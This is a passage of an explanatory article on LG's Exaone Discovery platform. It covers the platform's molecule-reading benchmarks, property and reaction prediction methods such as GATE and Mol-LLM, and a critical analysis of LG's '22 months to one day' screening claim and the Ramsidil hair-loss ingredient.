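| MolScribe | Specialised | 41.1% | 45.5% | 41.7% |
| MolNexTR | Specialised | 40.9% | 40.1% | – |
| DECIMER | Specialised | 22.8% | 29.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 30.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | General | 19.7% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General | – | 34.7% | 27.2% |

In 2025, LG compared ViMore with rivals including MolScribe and DECIMER. Beating them was a reasonable goal then but is a weaker claim now that MolParser-Mobile roughly doubles MolScribe's score on two sets. MolParser-Mobile's developers ran that comparison themselves, and their program has not been through Yang and colleagues' harder test.

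MolParser-Mobile is also small, with about 10 million parameters. Qwen3.5-397B is some 40,000 times larger but reads far fewer molecules correctly. MolParser-Mobile can process 1,520 molecules a second on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, recognition time is unlikely to hold up a chemistry project, and accuracy matters more.

Markush structures remain difficult for software to read. *MarkushGrapher-2* (2026) introduced a test drawn from the world's five largest patent offices, which handle about 90% of patent documents. On the 878 public examples, Andonian and colleagues' specialised MarkushGlyph model got 58.2% right, GPT-5.6 Sol 26.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%. A short explanation of the notation raised Claude's score to 25.9%, so much of its problem was the answer format. Companies have since released stronger general models, so the gap may have narrowed.

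A specialised reader and a general model can also work together, as they do in LG's design. In one experiment, *RxnExBench* (2026) gave general models the correct SMILES for every drawn molecule, linked to its identifier, and they extracted reactions from papers substantially better on every measure. The models still had to work out the rest of the page, such as which table row fills in the "R1" in a drawing and which footnote changes the temperature.

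## How does it predict properties and reactions and propose new molecules?

LG has not published the full design of Exaone Discovery. Its researchers have described several methods for predicting how molecules behave and for proposing new ones, but LG has publicly linked only denoising distillation to the platform. The other links in this table are inferences from shared researchers, patent filings and uses.

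| Method | Purpose | Evidence that Exaone Discovery uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising distillation | Predicting properties when measurements are scarce | LG describes it as the foundation of a cosmetics project that used the platform |
| GATE | Predicting many properties together | LG researchers used it to look for cooling fluids, a field in which LG also uses the platform |
| Mol-LLM | Predicting reactions and answering questions about molecules | Two co-authors are inventors on LG's US application for answering questions about documents |
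| Latent search | Proposing new designs | The inventors all worked on GATE |

It is also unclear how these methods relate to Universal Molecular Design and Neural Chemical Synthesis, the tools LG named in its 2023 demonstration.

### How a molecule becomes a number

A property prediction model takes a molecule's structure and returns a number, such as its boiling point. LG's published models treat the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, like the one ViMore assembles from a drawing. Leaving out hydrogen, the graph for ethanol has three points for the atoms and two lines for the bonds.

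Each atom starts with a few numbers that describe properties such as its element and whether it is in an aromatic ring (a stable kind of ring, like the one in aspirin). A graph neural network then updates these numbers in rounds. In each round it combines an atom's numbers with those of the atoms bonded to it, so after two rounds they also reflect atoms two bonds away.

A toy version shows why this helps. Suppose each carbon starts with the number 1 and each oxygen with 10. Ethanol and dimethyl ether have the same atoms, so the numbers add up to 12 in both. In one round, each atom's number becomes the sum of its own number and its neighbours':

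| Molecule | Order of atoms | Starting numbers | After one round | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | C–C–O | 1, 1, 10 | 2, 12, 11 | 25 |
| Dimethyl ether | C–O–C | 1, 10, 1 | 11, 12, 11 | 34 |

The totals now differ, so a model can predict different boiling points for the two substances. (The real ones are 78°C for ethanol and −24°C for dimethyl ether.)

A real network gives each atom a long list of numbers and learns to combine them. It then merges the atoms' lists into one for the whole molecule, called a latent vector. The last part of the network, called the head, turns this vector into a prediction. During training, the software compares predictions with measured values and adjusts the network to reduce the errors.

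The measured values are difficult to obtain because each one requires laboratory work. Ko (2025) writes in *Study on Denoising Distillation Model Using 3D Coordinates* that LG's materials projects share two problems. They need predictions for molecules unlike those in the training data, and they need models for new properties with little data. Public databases rarely include the molecules and properties that LG's sister companies care about.

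### Denoising distillation

Denoising distillation makes up for scarce measurements by first training a model on molecules' three-dimensional shapes. Ko calls it the foundation of the cosmetics project behind LG's claim of a one-day review. The method comes from *3D Denoisers are Good 2D Teachers* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2023), which LG presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. It follows the three stages of LG's US application 19/407,850. First, a "teacher" network learns from 3.7 million molecules with known shapes by predicting how far the researchers have moved each atom. Next, a "student" network learns to produce the same latent vectors as the teacher from the flat graph alone. Finally, the student trains on the property of interest.

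The first stage teaches the network some physics. When an atom is pushed out of its resting position, forces pull it back, much as a stretched spring would. Predicting how far the atom has moved is therefore roughly the same as predicting these forces, which affect many of the molecule's properties.

The second stage makes the method practical for screening because the student model needs only a molecule's atoms and bonds, which LG's reading software can extract from a drawing. Chemists need slow quantum-mechanical calculations to get an accurate shape for a new molecule, and they can't run them on millions of candidates.

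Cho and colleagues found that the student did 36.9% better on average than the same network trained from scratch at predicting four physical properties: melting point, boiling point, refractive index, and how a substance divides between water and an oily liquid. With only a tenth of the measurements, the student roughly matched the network trained from scratch on all of them. This is strong evidence that the method helps when data are scarce.

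The improvement was only 8.8% on ten public test sets, most of which concern drug activity, toxicity or side effects. On these sets, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.76. On ClinTox, which covers drugs that failed clinical trials because of toxicity, the score didn't improve. For a cosmetics company, this means the method is much better at predicting whether an ingredient will dissolve than whether it is safe.

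The student's advantage over rival training methods is also uneven. It beat an earlier method, 3DInfomax, by 15.8% on the public sets and 37.2% on the physical properties, but the two were close on most measures on QM9, a collection of 134,000 small molecules with computed properties.

### GATE and the sharing of data between properties

LG's Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder (GATE) deals with scarce data on one property by using measurements of others. For example, a liquid whose molecules attract each other strongly tends to have both a high boiling point and a high flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire. Thousands of measured boiling points therefore contain some information about flash points.

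In *Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder for Inductive Transfer in Regression Tasks*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave each property its own encoder, a network that turns a molecule into a latent vector. They also trained networks to translate between the vectors for different properties.

This is like lining up two maps of a city, one of streets and one of bus routes. Landmarks that appear on both maps show how to convert a position on one into a position on the other. In GATE, the landmarks are molecules and each property has its own map. Ko and colleagues treat the maps as views of a single curved surface. A small patch of that surface is nearly flat, so the software can measure short distances with straight lines.

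For each property, a transfer network moves the latent vector *z* to a position *m* on the shared surface, and an inverse transfer network moves it back. The software trains all the networks together by reducing a total loss:

total loss = regression + α × autoencoder + β × consistency + γ × mapping + δ × distance

The Greek letters are weights, and LG usually sets them all to 1. Each term is an average of squared differences:

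| Term | Difference between | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | The measured value *y* and the predicted value *ŷ* | Accurate predictions |
| Autoencoder | The original *z* and the *z* recovered after a trip to the shared surface and back | No loss of information in translation |
| Consistency | The positions *m* that two properties' networks give the same molecule | Landmarks in the same place on both maps |
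| Mapping | The measured value *y* and the value predicted from another property's translated vector | Useful translations |
| Distance | How far a small change to the molecule's representation moves *m* on each of the two maps | Matching surroundings as well as matching landmarks |

*Scalable Multi-Task Transfer Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2024), a follow-up paper, notes that information can transfer less well between two properties if their vectors are too far apart, which is why GATE needs the consistency term.

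The consistency and distance terms don't need measured values, so any molecule can help align the maps. Ko and colleagues found that the distance term greatly reduced overfitting, in which a model fits its training data closely but predicts poorly for new molecules. When they deliberately corrupted some of the training values, GATE's predictions for those molecules stayed closer to the true values than those of an ordinary multi-task model, which trains one shared network on several properties.

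GATE was tested on 23 pairs of properties from 14 datasets. When the molecules were split at random between training and testing, GATE had the lowest error in 12 pairs, and no other method led in more than four. A harder test kept molecules with the same core structure on the same side of the split, so the test molecules had cores that were absent from the training set. GATE then led in 13 pairs and came first or second in 18, and its average error was 14.3% below that of the next-best method.

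*Multitask Extension of Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extends GATE from pairs to larger groups of properties. This takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs to align grows much faster than the number of properties. With 34 properties, there are 561 pairs. *Task Addition in Multi-Task Learning by Geometrical Alignment* identifies this computational load as a limit on GATE and proposes a way to add properties with less computation.

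By October 2025 LG had a version of GATE that covered 34 properties. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalizable AI for Materials Discovery*, asked specialists in cosmetics, batteries, displays and other fields which properties mattered most to them. They compared GATE with 34 models of the same basic type, each trained on a single property. GATE's predictions correlated better with the true values for 23 properties. The separate models did better on the other 11, but only by 0.009 to 0.030 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, while GATE's gains reached 0.252. The paper does not mention Exaone Discovery, but Hormazabal and Han are among its authors, and the 34 properties would suit a platform that has to serve many of LG's companies.

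### Screening for several properties at once

A useful substance usually has to meet several requirements, and Kim and colleagues argue that separate models handle this badly. They call the problem disjoint-property bias. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 liquids have a high enough boiling point and 20% flow easily enough. If the two properties were independent, 40 liquids would meet both requirements. But larger molecules tend to boil at higher temperatures and flow less easily, so the true number might be only ten. In symbols:

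P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is negative when the requirements conflict. Here it is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. Leaving it out makes the expected number of suitable liquids four times too high.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that separate models make this mistake. In a screen, the software predicts both properties for each liquid and keeps those that pass both tests, without multiplying the two percentages. Two perfectly accurate models would find exactly the ten suitable liquids, even if LG had trained them separately. The bias can therefore come only from prediction errors, and GATE's lower error rates support it better than the proof does.

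In the first version of the abstract, Kim and colleagues said the bias led to false negatives, which are suitable molecules that a screen rejects. Four days later, they corrected this to false positives, which are unsuitable molecules that pass. They also stopped describing GATE as "ready-to-use".

### Mol-LLM and reaction prediction

GATE can't predict what two molecules will form when they react. LG's clearest published work on that question is *Mol-LLM* (Lee, Song and colleagues, February 2025), which introduced a chemistry language model of the same name. Korea University led the project, and three of the nine authors, including Hormazabal and Han, worked at LG AI Research.

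Mol-LLM receives each molecule both as a graph of atoms and bonds and as SELFIES, a text notation similar to SMILES but designed so that every string represents a valid molecule. A graph encoder and a second network compress the graph into 32 vectors, which a general language model with 7 billion parameters processes together with the text. The same model can predict a reaction, estimate a property or describe a molecule in words.

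Lee and colleagues found that simply adding the graph did little. In one test, they replaced either the text or the graph with that of a random molecule. The wrong text hurt performance much more than the wrong graph, which meant the model was getting most of its information from the text.

They therefore added a training stage that uses pairs of graphs, one correct and one altered. For example, if the right answer mentions an acid group, the altered graph has that group removed. The training loss is:

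−log σ[(β / |*y*|) × (log P(*y* | correct graph) − log P(*y* | altered graph) − γ)]

Here *y* is the right answer, |*y*| is its length, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more probable with the correct graph than with the altered one, so the model can no longer do well without using the graph. The constant β sets how strongly the training pushes for this gap, and γ sets how large a gap it aims for.

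The table shows how often several models gave exactly the recorded answer. Mol-Instructions and SMolInstruct are two public collections of chemistry questions, and BioT5+ and LlaSMol are earlier language models for chemistry.

| Task and collection | Mol-LLM | Mol-LLM without graphs | BioT5+ | LlaSMol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the product, Mol-Instructions | 93.6% | 92.8% | 86.4% | 74.3% |
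| Predict the product, SMolInstruct | 60.7% | – | 8.1% | 62.9% |
| Work back to the starting materials, Mol-Instructions | 56.4% | 55.8% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Predict the reagents, Mol-Instructions | 23.2% | 22.3% | 25.7% | – |

Mol-LLM was the best of these models at predicting reaction products on one collection and nearly the best on the other. The graphs added less than one percentage point on each reaction task, so most of its ability came from the text and the training examples. The graphs helped more with some properties, such as how readily a substance dissolves in fat, where they cut the prediction error by about a third. However, they made predictions worse on two of the five drug-related sets.

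The score for starting materials probably understates the model's usefulness. Chemists can often make a molecule in several ways, but the test counts only the recorded one as correct. The product scores may be less useful to a chemist than they look, because the reactions come largely from patents, which usually record the main product and leave out minor ones. Given the two ingredients of aspirin, a model trained on such records might predict aspirin but omit the acetic acid that also forms.

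A later version, which appeared at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, has an improved graph encoder. The abstract of *Mol-LLM* reports results that match or beat those of other chemistry language models, including on unfamiliar reactions.

LG's international patent application of December 2025 continues this work with a single chemistry model. According to the abstract on IPQwery, the model combines text with graphs, as Mol-LLM does, and its descriptions of molecules focus on the features that make each one unusual. This would address a problem in the Mol-LLM project, where about 290,000 of the 324,000 molecule descriptions in a public database were too short to be of much use in training. The abstract gives no test results. The systems compared with Mol-LLM in the table date from 2024, so it is not known how LG's reaction prediction compares with the best systems of 2026.

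### Proposing new molecules

A property model can score only the molecules it is given, so in its search for cooling fluids, LG generated candidates by combining chemicals on a computer. Kim and colleagues paired 44,707 alcohols with 46,016 acids, and the same alcohols with 10,719 chlorine compounds. This gave about 2.54 billion possible products, each of which would take one reaction to make from its ingredients.

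GATE processes 98 molecules a second on a single graphics card, so it would have taken about ten months to process the whole list. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model to imitate it. GATE calculates a vector for each ingredient once, and the smaller model estimates a product's properties from the vectors of its two ingredients. The smaller model processes 3,000 molecules a second, which would cut the time to about ten days. GATE then rechecks the products that pass this rougher test.

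This approach can find only combinations of known ingredients. LG's pending US patent application 19/630,457 describes a more open-ended search. According to the abstract on IPQwery, the system turns the characteristics a user wants into points in a low-dimensional space and improves those points with a genetic algorithm. It then expands the best points into full-length latent vectors and passes them to a multi-task model, presumably one like GATE.

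A genetic algorithm imitates breeding by repeatedly combining the best solutions found so far. In a hypothetical example, the compressed space has just two dimensions and the user wants a liquid that boils at a high temperature and flows easily. One round might go like this:

1. The software draws four points at random: A (0.2, 1.0), B (0.8, −0.4), C (−1.1, 0.3) and D (1.5, 1.2).
2. It scores them by how well they meet the user's aim. A gets 0.7, B 0.6, C 0.2 and D 0.1.
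3. It drops C and D.
4. It takes the first coordinate from B and the second from A to make a new point, (0.8, 1.0).
5. It changes the new point slightly at random, to (0.7, 1.1).
6. It scores this point at 0.8, better than either parent, and keeps it for the next round.

The compression makes the search easier because there are far fewer numbers to vary. The compressed space also follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with typical examples near the centre, so points there are more likely to correspond to something realistic.

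The abstract doesn't explain how the software scores the points during the search. It also stops at the full-length vector, which the system would still need to convert into atoms and bonds or match to a known molecule with a similar vector. The abstract doesn't mention molecules at all, so the idea that LG uses this search for chemistry is based on the inventors' work on GATE.

The same application covers a warning for unrealistic requests. The system calculates how hard it will be to produce what the user asked for and suggests changes that would make it easier. For example, if someone wanted a liquid that boils above 300°C but flows like water, it might suggest accepting a lower boiling point.

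### Filters for synthesis and by-products

A promising molecule is of little use if nobody can make it, or if making it also produces something harmful. To keep their molecules practical to make, Kim and colleagues allowed only two well-known reactions that each work in a single step under mild conditions. They tested the approach by making one of the products in the laboratory and obtained 87% of the maximum possible amount. For candidates that passed the property tests, they also considered price and whether suppliers could deliver tonnes of the material.

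They used simple structural rules to remove unsuitable molecules:

- no fluorine, bromine or iodine, because of toxicity, regulation and damage to the ozone layer
- no sulphur, which can cause corrosion, bad smells and discolouration
- no aromatic rings, which can cause odours and in some cases cancer
- no rings of three or four atoms, which tend to be unstable

The researchers allowed chlorine in the ingredients because one of the reactions needs it, then removed any product that still contained it. Rules like these are fast to apply, but they suit only one use. The ban on aromatic rings, for example, would rule out aspirin and most other drugs.

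Harmful by-products, which LG also wanted to avoid in its cosmetics project, are harder to screen for. A reaction model could help by predicting what else might form from the ingredients, but it would have to return all the likely products. If an alcohol has two different places where an acid can attach, the reaction can produce three substances, with the acid attached at the first place, the second, or both. A model that returns only the most likely product would miss the other two. Mol-LLM keeps five possible answers as it writes, but these are alternative predictions of the recorded product, not a list of expected impurities.

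### Why unfamiliar molecules cause errors

All these models learn from known molecules, but the platform is meant to find new ones. Lee and colleagues' results for BioT5+, which was trained on Mol-Instructions, show the problem most clearly. It predicted 86.4% of products correctly on that collection but only 8.1% on SMolInstruct, which has more complex and varied molecules. Mol-LLM's fall from 93.6% to 60.7% is weaker evidence of this problem because its training data included both collections, which suggests that SMolInstruct is harder.

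LG's denoising distillation has a similar weakness. The molecules in its first training stage averaged 14 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Cho and colleagues found only limited gains on two sets of molecules that averaged about 34 atoms, which is about the size of many drugs, and suggested that the difference in size caused this.

Kim and colleagues tested GATE on 18 electrically insulating liquids that differed greatly from its training data. They could check its predictions of five properties against measurements or published values. The correlation between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.96 for density to 0.65 for specific heat, the energy needed to warm a given amount of a substance by one degree. GATE did better than the single-property models on all five. Its average error was 74% smaller for density but only 24% smaller for specific heat, which had 387 training values. GATE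 was still much better at ranking the liquids by specific heat, since the single-property model's correlation was only about 0.19.

These results support LG's claim that sharing data between properties helps with unfamiliar molecules, but the sample is very small. Even if all 18 liquids had a known specific heat, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 would run from about 0.26 to 0.86. GATE had also selected four of the liquids itself. The comparison was only with single-property models, so it doesn't show whether GATE still beats other ways of sharing data.

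The result for decomposition temperature, the temperature at which a substance breaks down, is also hard to interpret. Chemists often measure it by heating a sample and recording when it loses weight, but a liquid also loses weight when it evaporates. Kim and colleagues found that many published decomposition temperatures for liquids were almost the same as the boiling points. A model trained on this data may partly be predicting boiling points. The researchers used the same technique to check their own liquids, so a good match between prediction and measurement doesn't prove that GATE can predict the temperature at which a liquid will decompose.

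They found other errors in public data. A database may list a boiling point of 61°C without mentioning that the chemist measured it at very low pressure, or record a flash point of "above 100°C" as exactly 100°C. A better model can't fully correct for errors like these, because they affect both its training data and its test data.

Even small error rates matter in a large search, because suitable molecules are rare. Suppose 100 molecules in a million are suitable, and a model correctly passes 90 of them but also passes 0.1% of the rest. The shortlist would have about 1,090 molecules, of which only 8% would be suitable. A genetic algorithm can make this worse, because it looks for the highest predicted scores, and some of those belong to molecules whose properties the model has overestimated. Such mistakes are most likely for molecules unlike those in the training data, which a search for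 something new tends to produce.

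## What does the claim of 22 months cut to one day mean?

LG's main evidence for the platform's speed is a search for cosmetic ingredients. According to Financial News, LG used Exaone Discovery to check more than 40 million substances for the properties a cosmetic needs, ease of synthesis, and the risk of generating harmful substances. LG said the review took one day, down from 22 months.

Financial News described the 40 million items as predictions of what each synthesis would give. That is more plausible than Asia Business Daily's phrase "synthesized substances", which suggests that LG had already made them. A computer can easily generate a list of that length, and LG's list of possible cooling fluids was more than 60 times as long.

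### Where the figure comes from

LG may have used the 22-month figure before its announcement of 3 February 2026, but it doesn't appear in news reports of two events in 2025. In July, Financial News' *New Drug Development·AI Robots… LG 'Exaone Ecosystem' Outshines Meta* (2025) reported that a medical Exaone model cuts diagnosis from two weeks to under a minute. In October, Lim Woo-hyung told a Korean electronics show that LG Household & Health Care was already using Exaone to discover cosmetic ingredients, but Asia Business Daily's report of his remarks has no figure for the time saved.

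The 22-month figure appeared again in September 2026, with a much shorter list of candidates. Nam reported that the platform had screened 420,000 candidates in one day and picked out ramsidil, an ingredient meant to help prevent hair loss, and that this process typically takes 22 months. LG AI Research, which spells the name Rhamsydil, had given the same number of candidates in July but no earlier duration to compare with the one day.

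It is unclear how the two lists are related. LG may have run two projects, since its July page lists hair-care ingredients and cosmetics as separate fields. It may instead have used a rough filter to cut 40 million substances to 420,000, then examined those more closely. Or one of the figures may be wrong by a factor of 100, since 100 times 420,000 is 42 million, which would fit "more than 40 million". None of these possibilities explains how LG counted the 22 months.

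### The arithmetic

Checking 40 million substances in a day means checking about 460 a second, which is realistic for software. At GATE's speed of 98 molecules a second per graphics card, five cards could check them all in a day.

Twenty-two months is about 670 days, so covering the same list in that time would require checking about 60,000 substances a day. Laboratory robots can test ready-made samples for a single effect at roughly that rate, but somebody has to make the samples first.

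LG's 2023 forecast put conventional development at more than 10,000 trial syntheses and 40 months. If both figures describe the same project, its chemists would carry out roughly eight syntheses a day.

| | 40 million substances | 420,000 substances |
|---|---|---|
| Rate needed to finish in one day | 460 a second | 5 a second |
| Rate needed to finish in 22 months | 60,000 a day | 630 a day |
| Time needed at eight syntheses a day | About 13,000 years | About 140 years |

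The 22 months therefore can't be the time a laboratory took to make and test everything on the list, even if the list had only 420,000 substances.

### What the 22 months could describe

| Possible meaning | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Making and testing every substance on the list | Ruled out by the arithmetic |
| Running older software on the same list | Possible at about 0.7 substances a second, but neither February report mentions older software |
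| One earlier project at an LG company | Fits the phrase "previously took", but neither February report identifies such a project |
| The usual time to find a new ingredient | Fits Nam's report and the way Financial News introduces the claim |

The last reading has the most support. Nam calls 22 months the typical length of the discovery process, and Financial News introduces the claim by describing cosmetics development as repeated cycles of design, laboratory synthesis and testing. In 22 months of such cycles, chemists would make perhaps a few thousand substances and never consider most of the 40 million.

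LG gives the same 22 months for a list of 40 million and a list of 420,000. If that were the time needed to work through a list, the longer one should take about 95 times as long. Unless one of the list sizes is a mistake, this also suggests that 22 months is a standard duration for finding an ingredient by the old method.

On this reading, LG is comparing a process that includes laboratory work with a computer search that doesn't, and the time saved on a whole project would be much smaller than the claim suggests. For example, if chemists spend six of the 22 months choosing what to make and 16 months making and testing it, software that does the choosing in a day cuts the project to about 16 months, a saving of 27%. If better choices also halve the laboratory work, the project takes about eight months. Most of the saving then comes from the better choices, and the total would barely change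 if the software took a week instead of a day.

If LG meant older software running on the same list, the comparison would be fair and the new system would be about 670 times faster. But faster computing wouldn't show that LG finds usable ingredients any sooner.

### How the claim compares with LG's other figures

LG has published several figures for the platform's benefits, and they cover different stages of development.

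| Figure | Improvement | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| "Dozens of times" faster (2026) | Roughly 24 to 99 times | Identifying promising candidates |
| 22 months to one day (2026) | About 670 times | A computer search, probably compared with the usual discovery process |
| 40 months to five (2023 forecast) | Eight times | Research and development as a whole |
| More than 10,000 trial syntheses to dozens (2023 forecast) | At least 100 times | Making substances in the laboratory |

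The first two figures come from the same announcement but differ by a factor of at least seven. At "dozens of times" the old speed, a 22-month review would take between one and four weeks. LG may have meant "dozens" as the typical speedup across its projects and chosen the cosmetics search as an especially good result. The "dozens" figure could also include work that the one-day figure omits, such as preparing the data.

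The 2023 forecast is easier to interpret because it leaves time for laboratory work. In its English material, LG said the platform predicts "various experimental processes" and suggests the best method. LG expected this to prevent most of chemists' failed syntheses.

The forecast also suggests how much time work other than synthesis takes. If "dozens" means about 50, the number of syntheses falls 200-fold but the total time falls only eightfold. At eight a day, 50 syntheses would take about a week of the five months. LG presumably expected to spend the rest on work that better predictions shorten less, such as testing the substances.

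A cut from 40 months to five is therefore a better guide to the time LG hoped a company would save than a cut from 22 months to one day.

### Why speed is not accuracy

A screen can be very fast and still return mostly unsuitable molecules. Suppose that 400 of the 40 million substances are suitable. The software correctly passes 90% of them and wrongly passes 0.1% of the rest:

- suitable substances passed: 0.9 × 400 = 360
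- unsuitable substances passed: 0.001 × 39,999,600 ≈ 40,000
- suitable share of the shortlist: 360 ÷ 40,360 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the substances on the shortlist are unsuitable, although the software judged 99.9% of all the substances correctly. In the earlier example of a million molecules, with the same error rates, 8% of the shortlist was suitable. The share is lower here because only one substance in 100,000 is suitable, instead of one in 10,000.

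The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of unsuitable substances that the software wrongly passes. The last column below shows how many substances a chemist picking at random from the shortlist would have to make, on average, to find a suitable one.

| False-positive rate | Unsuitable substances passed | Suitable share of shortlist | Syntheses per suitable substance |
|---|---|---|---|
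| 1% | 400,000 | 0.09% | 1,112 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.001% | 400 | 47% | 2 |

A chemist picking at random from the original 40 million candidates would need about 100,000 syntheses to find one suitable substance, so even a poor shortlist that cuts this to 112 is a large improvement. Reaching the "dozens" in LG's 2023 forecast would require a false-positive rate somewhat below 0.1%. In practice, chemists would start with the highest-scoring candidates, which helps if the scores are reliable for unfamiliar molecules.

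Faster software doesn't change any of these numbers. A faster model can also be less accurate, which is why LG's researchers used GATE to recheck the cooling fluids that passed theirs.

The software also rejects 40 of the 400 suitable substances. These errors are harder to notice, because chemists don't normally make the substances that a screen rejects.

Wrongly passing a harmful substance could hurt someone if later tests also miss the problem, which is more serious than wasting a chemist's time on a substance that is hard to make. Denoising distillation also improved LG's predictions of toxicity much less than its predictions of physical properties.

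### What remains after screening

A cosmetic ingredient that passes the screen still has to go through most of the usual development work:

1. Chemists synthesise it, purify it and confirm that they have made the right substance.
2. They measure its properties and test whether it has the intended effect.
3. Safety specialists check for problems such as skin irritation, including any caused by impurities.
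4. Formulators mix it into a product and check that the product stays stable in storage.
5. The company tests the product on people if it wants to claim a particular benefit.
6. The company completes any registration that the law requires and arranges production in large quantities.

LG Chem's work on 3HP, an ingredient made from plant oil by fermentation, gives an idea of how long the later steps take, though 3HP has no reported connection with Exaone Discovery. In October 2024, LG Chem already knew how to make 3HP and had promising results from non-clinical tests. According to LG's *기능성 화장품 新원료 개발 나선다* (2024), LG Chem and its partner Daebong LS still had to choose suitable products, develop stable formulations and test their effects on people. They aimed to finish the clinical evaluation by 2025, so the plan allowed up to 14 months for work that begins long after a computer search ends.

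LG hopes to speed up the synthesis and testing with its planned autonomous laboratory. Kim reported that the software will choose the experiments most worth doing, after checking for chemical hazards and whether the equipment can handle the temperatures and pressures. It will run more precise experiments on promising groups of molecules and search more widely where it has little information. Park Je-seop, who leads a team introducing AI into LG Chem's research, said that such a laboratory also needs reproducible data, safety standards and records of anything unusual. People would still make the final decisions. Robots could make and measure samples around the clock, but they could do little to shorten a six-month storage test.

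### What data would test the claim

The most useful missing detail is what the 22 months covered. LG would need to say when the period began and ended, how many substances its chemists considered and made, and whether the figure comes from one project or an average. It would need to give the same details for the one day, which may cover only the final run of the software and leave out the time spent collecting measurements, training the models and generating the list. That time matters less if LG can reuse the models, but it still counts toward the first project.

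LG's accounts of the two searches don't give the size of the shortlist, so it is unclear how much work the screen left for the laboratory. Researchers could feasibly test 40 candidates, but 40,000 would need another round of screening. Nam reports only that the platform identified ramsidil as the most suitable candidate.

The best test of accuracy would be the share of synthesised candidates that meet the requirements in the laboratory. That share needs a comparison, because 10% could be excellent for one kind of ingredient and ordinary for another. LG could ask experienced chemists to choose from the same list as the software, then synthesise equal numbers of both sets of choices and have them tested by people who don't know who chose which.

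Such a test would need enough syntheses to make chance an unlikely explanation for the result. Suppose five of the software's 50 choices worked and only one of the chemists' 50 did. Even if both were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. LG would also need to make some of the rejected substances to estimate how many good ones the screen misses. Suitable substances are so rare that a random sample of the rejects would probably contain none, so making those that narrowly failed would be more informative.

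The Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology plans to test the platform's candidates, which could eventually provide some of this data. 구 reported that the institute and LG will also work on standardising chemical research data. That would make results from different laboratories easier to compare, especially if the laboratories record failed candidates as well as successful ones.

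## Which materials and drugs have been developed with it?

LG has publicly shown two substances that it credits to Exaone Discovery, a hair-loss ingredient called Ramsidil and a cooling fluid for data centres. The Investor (2026) reported that LG displayed samples of both in July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. Neither was on sale at the time, and reports from LG's AI event in September mention no launch. LG has also begun designing an obesity drug with a partner. It lists battery materials among the platform's uses but has not named any that the platform found.

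### Ramsidil, the hair-loss ingredient

LG Household & Health Care and LG AI Research found Ramsidil in the one-day search of more than 420,000 candidates. The name, 람시딜 in Korean, also appears in English as Rhamsydil or Lamsidil.

LG AI Research says Ramsidil works "without steroid-derived compounds". This probably refers to finasteride and dutasteride, two hair-loss drugs with steroid-like structures that lower the level of a hormone involved in balding. Ramsidil isn't unique in this respect, since minoxidil, the other common treatment, isn't a steroid either.

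The evidence that Ramsidil works is thin. LG AI Research says the ingredient has shown "hair-loss prevention efficacy" and that the findings were presented at the World Congress for Hair Research. Its account omits the trial design, dose, duration and size of effect, and whether the researchers tested Ramsidil on people or only on cells or hair follicles in a dish. The news reports don't include these details either.

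A comparison group matters because hair counts can change without any treatment. In a hypothetical trial, people who use a tonic with the new ingredient go from 120 hairs in a small patch of scalp to 126, while people who use the same tonic without the ingredient go from 120 to 124. The ingredient therefore adds two hairs, but without the second group it would appear to add six.

Sources disagree about whether Ramsidil has reached the market. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Exaone Innovation Cases at the World’s Leading Machine Learning Conference* (2026) called it "discovered and commercialized using AI" and said LG had shown the actual product. LG AI Research wrote twice in its account of the same conference that it was still preparing the ingredient for commercialisation, and The Investor reported the same. LG's version is more credible because a company has little reason to hide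 that its product is on sale. The Asia Business Daily's wording may be a loose translation.

Ramsidil was therefore not on sale in July 2026. In September, Nam still described it only as a substance that could help prevent hair loss and named no product containing it.

Ramsidil could launch at different times in different countries. *Shiny Hair, Thick and Lush* (Han and Kim, 2026) explains that South Korea allows functional cosmetics to claim to relieve hair-loss symptoms. The United States treats products with such claims as over-the-counter drugs, Japan as quasi-drugs, and China as special-use cosmetics that each need an efficacy evaluation. LG Household & Health Care already sells a hair-loss brand, Dr. Groot, in several markets, including the United States. If it adds Ramsidil to that range, South Korea would be the easiest place to start.

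### Other cosmetic ingredients

LG's best-known screening claim, the review of 40 million substances in one day, also concerns cosmetics. LG has not named an ingredient from that search, unless it was the same project as the search for Ramsidil. None of the reports from July to September 2026 names a cosmetic on sale that contains an ingredient from Exaone Discovery.

Han and Kim visited LG Household & Health Care's formulation laboratory on 29 July, where the company demonstrated a Dr. Groot hair treatment that turns from a liquid into a warm cream on wet hair and becomes 800 times as viscous. The reporters presented the treatment as a formulation technology and didn't mention Ramsidil or Exaone. The omission is only weak evidence that no such product existed, because a laboratory that shows products to foreign buyers might not discuss an ingredient before its launch.

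According to the same article, LG's rival Amorepacific has also used AI to look for hair-care ingredients. It analysed more than 8,000 ingredients with AI and molecular modelling, and developed Tripeptide-132, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that strengthens the keratin in hair. Amorepacific said the hair's tensile strength increased by up to 44% in its in-house tests. That figure also comes from the ingredient's maker, but the company at least specified what it measured. LG screened about 50 times as many candidates for Ramsidil, but that doesn't show which ingredient works better.

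### The cooling fluid for data centres

GS Caltex, a South Korean oil refiner, is working with LG AI Research on a liquid for immersion cooling. The liquid has to carry heat away from submerged servers without conducting electricity, while also meeting several other requirements.

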